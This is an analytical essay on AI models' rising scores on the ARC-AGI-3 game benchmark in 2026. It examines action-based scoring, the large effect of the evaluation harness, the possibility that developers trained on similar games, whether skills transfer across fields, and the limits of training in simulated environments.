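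Scores depend on how many actions a model takes. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model needs a, the model earns

min(1.15, h/a)²

for that level, and later levels count for more. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. A score of 30% therefore doesn't mean that a model won 30% of the games.

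The foundation says people can solve all the games, but it counted a game as solvable if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from play logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### From 0.5% to 62.7%

The models of early 2026 did very poorly on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 attempts by the two models, which both scored below 1%. They often identified what a control did but not how to use it. In one game, Opus 4.7 found within six moves that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined these actions to copy the target picture.

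The models also mistook new games for old ones, including Tetris, Frogger and CoinRun. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout and wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply. ARC Prize blames the models' training data. If the confusion comes from pretraining text about games, it need not reflect a problem with either the environments or the algorithm used in reinforcement learning.

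Winning one level did not always help a model with the next. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 moves under the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The next level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept acting on that assumption and never recovered. A web-shop agent that buys the first product listed makes a similar mistake, because a reward that fits several rules can strengthen the wrong one. Opus 4.7 made its mistake within a single session, without any change to its weights.

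Later models did much better under the same basic test conditions:

| Date in 2026 | Best model | Score on private games |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July, before Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model also finished five public games that no earlier model had beaten. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize attributes the model's lead to stronger logical reasoning. This does not establish whether the stronger reasoning came from new training environments, a new algorithm or a better base model.

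ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra turns each game into its own compact notation, listing objects, coordinates, rules and planned moves. In its best test conditions, which differed from those in the table, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models, even models that could finish the games.

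This result supports an argument from the laboratories, reported by Patel, that slow learning in training matters little if the finished model learns quickly during a session. But the measure counts only actions in the game, not how much the model thinks between them. The test that produced 62.7% cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

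### Two scores for the same model

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same private games in September. The two scores came from different harnesses, the programs that pass information between a game and a model. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model has to write down anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets long, using features that OpenAI designed.

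| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's training was the same in both columns, so the difference between its scores can't be progress. News reports nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own launch coverage made this mistake.

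OpenAI had already shown how much the harness matters. In July, it ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with ARC Prize's harness and got 13.3%. The score rose to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and condensed long histories instead of cutting them off. OpenAI has an interest in attributing a low score to the harness, but the size of the effect is consistent with ARC Prize's own results for Astra. The scores also suggest that Astra is a real improvement on Sol. With OpenAI's own memory management, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games and Astra scored 99.9% on the harder private ones, although the two harnesses may have differed in detail.

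Part of the harness effect, the gap between 62.7% and 99.9%, may be a failure to generalise from one interface to another. OpenAI says it trains its models to keep their private reasoning throughout a conversation, so the Standard harness is unfamiliar to them as well as less helpful. The rest of the gap would come from lost information, since any player would do worse if they had to work out the game again after every move. Training a copy of the model with the Standard harness and testing it on new games would show how much of the gap comes from unfamiliarity.

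The scores without reasoning fit this explanation. With the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with reasoning switched off as on the low reasoning setting. That harness discards private reasoning but keeps the model's written replies, so a model that can think only in its replies may remember more.

By November, several models had nearly perfect scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2. These are probably Provider Adapter results. If so, they should be compared with Astra's 99.9%, and the harness again accounts for most of the rise from 62.7% to 100% in two months.

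### Whether the games were really unfamiliar

No model could have trained on the private games unless they leaked, but developers could have trained models on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a process in which a developer asks a model to invent tasks in the style of a benchmark, solve them and check the solutions, then trains it on the resulting reasoning. Repeating this process can produce millions of tasks. The foundation calls the result domain-specific overfitting.

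The foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. In both, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think such puzzles as grids of numbers, without naming the benchmark or saying which number stood for which colour. The model's reasoning still matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as the benchmark's colour code does. The model had evidently been trained on a good deal of ARC data, though this doesn't show how much that raised its score.

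The official ARC-AGI-3 rankings are meant to exclude, as far as possible, systems specially prepared for the games. But testing a model through a company's ordinary interface can't show what the company trained it on, and ARC Prize reports nothing about Astra's training data. The risk that a model has trained on the games is greater for the public ones. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports nearly perfect results on the public games but warns that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games did. The researchers hid the games' names, but a model could still recognise a game from its appearance.

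Astra's score doesn't show whether OpenAI trained it on thousands of similar games. If it did, the private games would still have had unfamiliar rules that Astra had to work out, much as DeepMind's AdA did. The result would then support the data-diversity explanation, but only for new rules within a familiar kind of game. If OpenAI used no similar games, Astra's skill came from quite different work, such as programming, and the transfer was much more impressive.

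### How far scores on different benchmarks rise together

If models learn general skills, a model that does well on one benchmark should tend to do well on others. ARC Prize lists nine models, dated between 7 October and 17 November 2026, with scores on all three of its benchmarks:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
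| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Mercury 3 Preview | 88.5% | 61.8% | 0.17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| Muse Spark Open | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.42% |

The models rank in nearly the same order on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, with a rank correlation of 0.88 (1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones). Most of that correlation comes from the gap between the top four models and the other five. Among those five alone, the correlation is only 0.3, but five models are too few to draw any conclusion.

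A high correlation is also a poor measure of how far a skill carries over. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, is 2 points behind the leaders on ARC-AGI-1 and about 95 points behind on ARC-AGI-3. Different harnesses may account for some of the roughly 95-point gap. Claude Opus 5 is a fairer comparison because its score came from the Standard harness. The version that ARC Prize tested on all three benchmarks beat Inkling by 1 point on ARC-AGI-1 and 6.6 points on ARC-AGI-2, but scored almost 12 times as high on ARC-AGI-3.

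This would be expected if developers had trained heavily on puzzles like those in the older benchmarks, as the foundation suspects. However, Inkling 2 Small may also be too small to keep track of a long game, which the older puzzles don't require.

Scores on different benchmarks could rise together even if models learned only separate skills. A company with more money can pay for a larger model, more computing and more environments in every field, so its model would lead on most benchmarks even if no skill carried over from one to another. If companies also take ideas for their environments from published tests, as Sutskever suspects, the correlation between scores would be higher still.

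### Commercial video games

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues write that when a language model plays an unfamiliar game, "the result is almost certain failure". Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* reports their argument that models become very good at particular games but can fail when the design changes slightly.

The strongest current models no longer do poorly at every unseen game. Astra has done well at dozens of them. OpenAI also cites GPT-5.6 Sol's win in a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. However, the model's training data may well have covered the first game in the series.

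Togelius and his colleagues propose a much harder test. A model would have to win the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without training on any of them, in about the time a person needs. ARC-AGI-3 games are turn-based, follow fixed rules and have a definite end. Commercial games may require quick reactions in a three-dimensional world, and some let players choose their own goals. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have a narrow format and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

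Even if models failed the harder test, that wouldn't show whether the cause was their training data or the learning algorithm. People bring years of experience with objects to a new game, and designers build games around what people find intuitive. A model could fail because its training data lacked that experience, or because it learned poorly from the data it had.

### Work that is hard to simulate

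Models' uneven performance outside games may be more informative than their performance in them. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) asks why models have transformed programming and mathematics but changed law, architecture and sales much less. He attributes this to the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a simulated training environment and the situation it imitates.

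The robotics company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation, and the real robot then walked without further adjustment. Walking is easy to simulate because the floor doesn't react in complicated ways. Using a hammer is harder to simulate because the forces between hammer and hand have to be right. If they are slightly wrong, the robot may learn a grip that works only in the simulation.

Lee argues that programming is like walking because a programming language has exact rules, so code that works in training also works elsewhere. Much of mathematics is similar, because a computer can check proofs written in the language Lean. But most office work involves other people, and nobody knows how to simulate people accurately. Lee therefore doubts that AI will cause massive disruption in other professions in 2027 or 2028.

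Lee's hammer example is less clear than he suggests. The clip shows simulated hands, so a difference between simulation and reality can't explain why the policy that learned by trial and error gripped the hammer awkwardly. Another policy, which also learned from human demonstrations, held it more naturally. Changing how the policy learned improved the grip here, which fits the algorithmic explanation at least as well as Lee's.

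In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel used a similar argument to explain slow progress in computer use, where a model operates ordinary websites and programs. Success is often easy to check, since an order either went through or didn't, but he thinks a model needs thousands of identical attempts, which are hard to provide. If a thousand agents practised the same checkout on Amazon's website, the company would detect and block them, so developers have to build imitations of such sites, which currently takes a lot of labour.

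Patel says computer use is also held back because models see much less good visual material than text in pretraining, and because video quickly fills up their working memory. Computer use could therefore still lag even if environments became plentiful. He expects rapid progress once models can write faithful copies of common applications. OpenAI now describes Astra as "the world's best computer use model", but this claim to be ahead of its rivals doesn't show that computer use has caught up with programming, or that better environments caused any improvement.

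Both Lee and Patel assume that skills transfer poorly between fields. If a model could apply what it learned from programming to sales, developers wouldn't need to simulate customers. Lee and Patel's examples, if accurate, show that transfer is limited, but a model that learned from varied experience as well as a person does might not need so many environments.

A model that scores well on unfamiliar games isn't necessarily useful for ordinary work either. After GPT-6.2 reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #197* that the model was more intelligent but a step back in many kinds of usefulness, and that he still mostly used Claude Opus 5.5. This is one user's opinion, but it matches the gap Sutskever described between test results and everyday work.

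### Why the rise doesn't settle the dispute

Developers publish little about their training environments. On its launch page, OpenAI describes Astra as the product of years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Google's 14-page model card for Gemini 4 Argon describes the usual kinds of data and typical methods, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *Gemini 4 Argon*. DeepSeek, by contrast, listed how many problems of each kind it used for R1. Without at least that much detail, outsiders cannot tell whether a new model was trained on more environments, more varied ones or close imitations of the test.

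The models also differ in too many other ways to isolate one cause. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, OpenAI may have enlarged the network, improved the pretraining data, added environments and changed the learning algorithm. Any of these changes could have raised the ARC-AGI-3 score, and their effects may depend on each other, since larger models sometimes gain more from varied training. Comparing models from different companies is even less informative. Tu and colleagues could attribute their gains to the number of domains because they kept the number of tasks and the algorithm fixed. ARC Prize varied Astra's harness and its reasoning setting separately, but neither is part of the model's training.

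The two explanations do make different predictions, but mostly about things that outsiders can't observe:

| Observation | If narrow data is the main cause | If the algorithm is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on unfamiliar games rise steeply | Expected as training becomes broader | Expected if the method improved or training included similar games |
| Work that is hard to simulate lags behind | Expected, because training covers it poorly | Expected, because skills from other fields don't carry over |
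| A model still fails at new tasks in a field where it trained on many varied environments | Not expected | Expected |
| A new algorithm raises scores on unfamiliar tasks with the same data and base model | At most a small gain | A large gain |

Unless developers also changed their methods, the steep rise in scores is evidence against the strongest version of the algorithmic explanation, in which no amount of data would help. The uneven performance across professions fits both explanations. If a model kept failing in a field after training on many varied environments from it, that would be much stronger evidence against the data-diversity explanation, but only the developer would know which environments were used.
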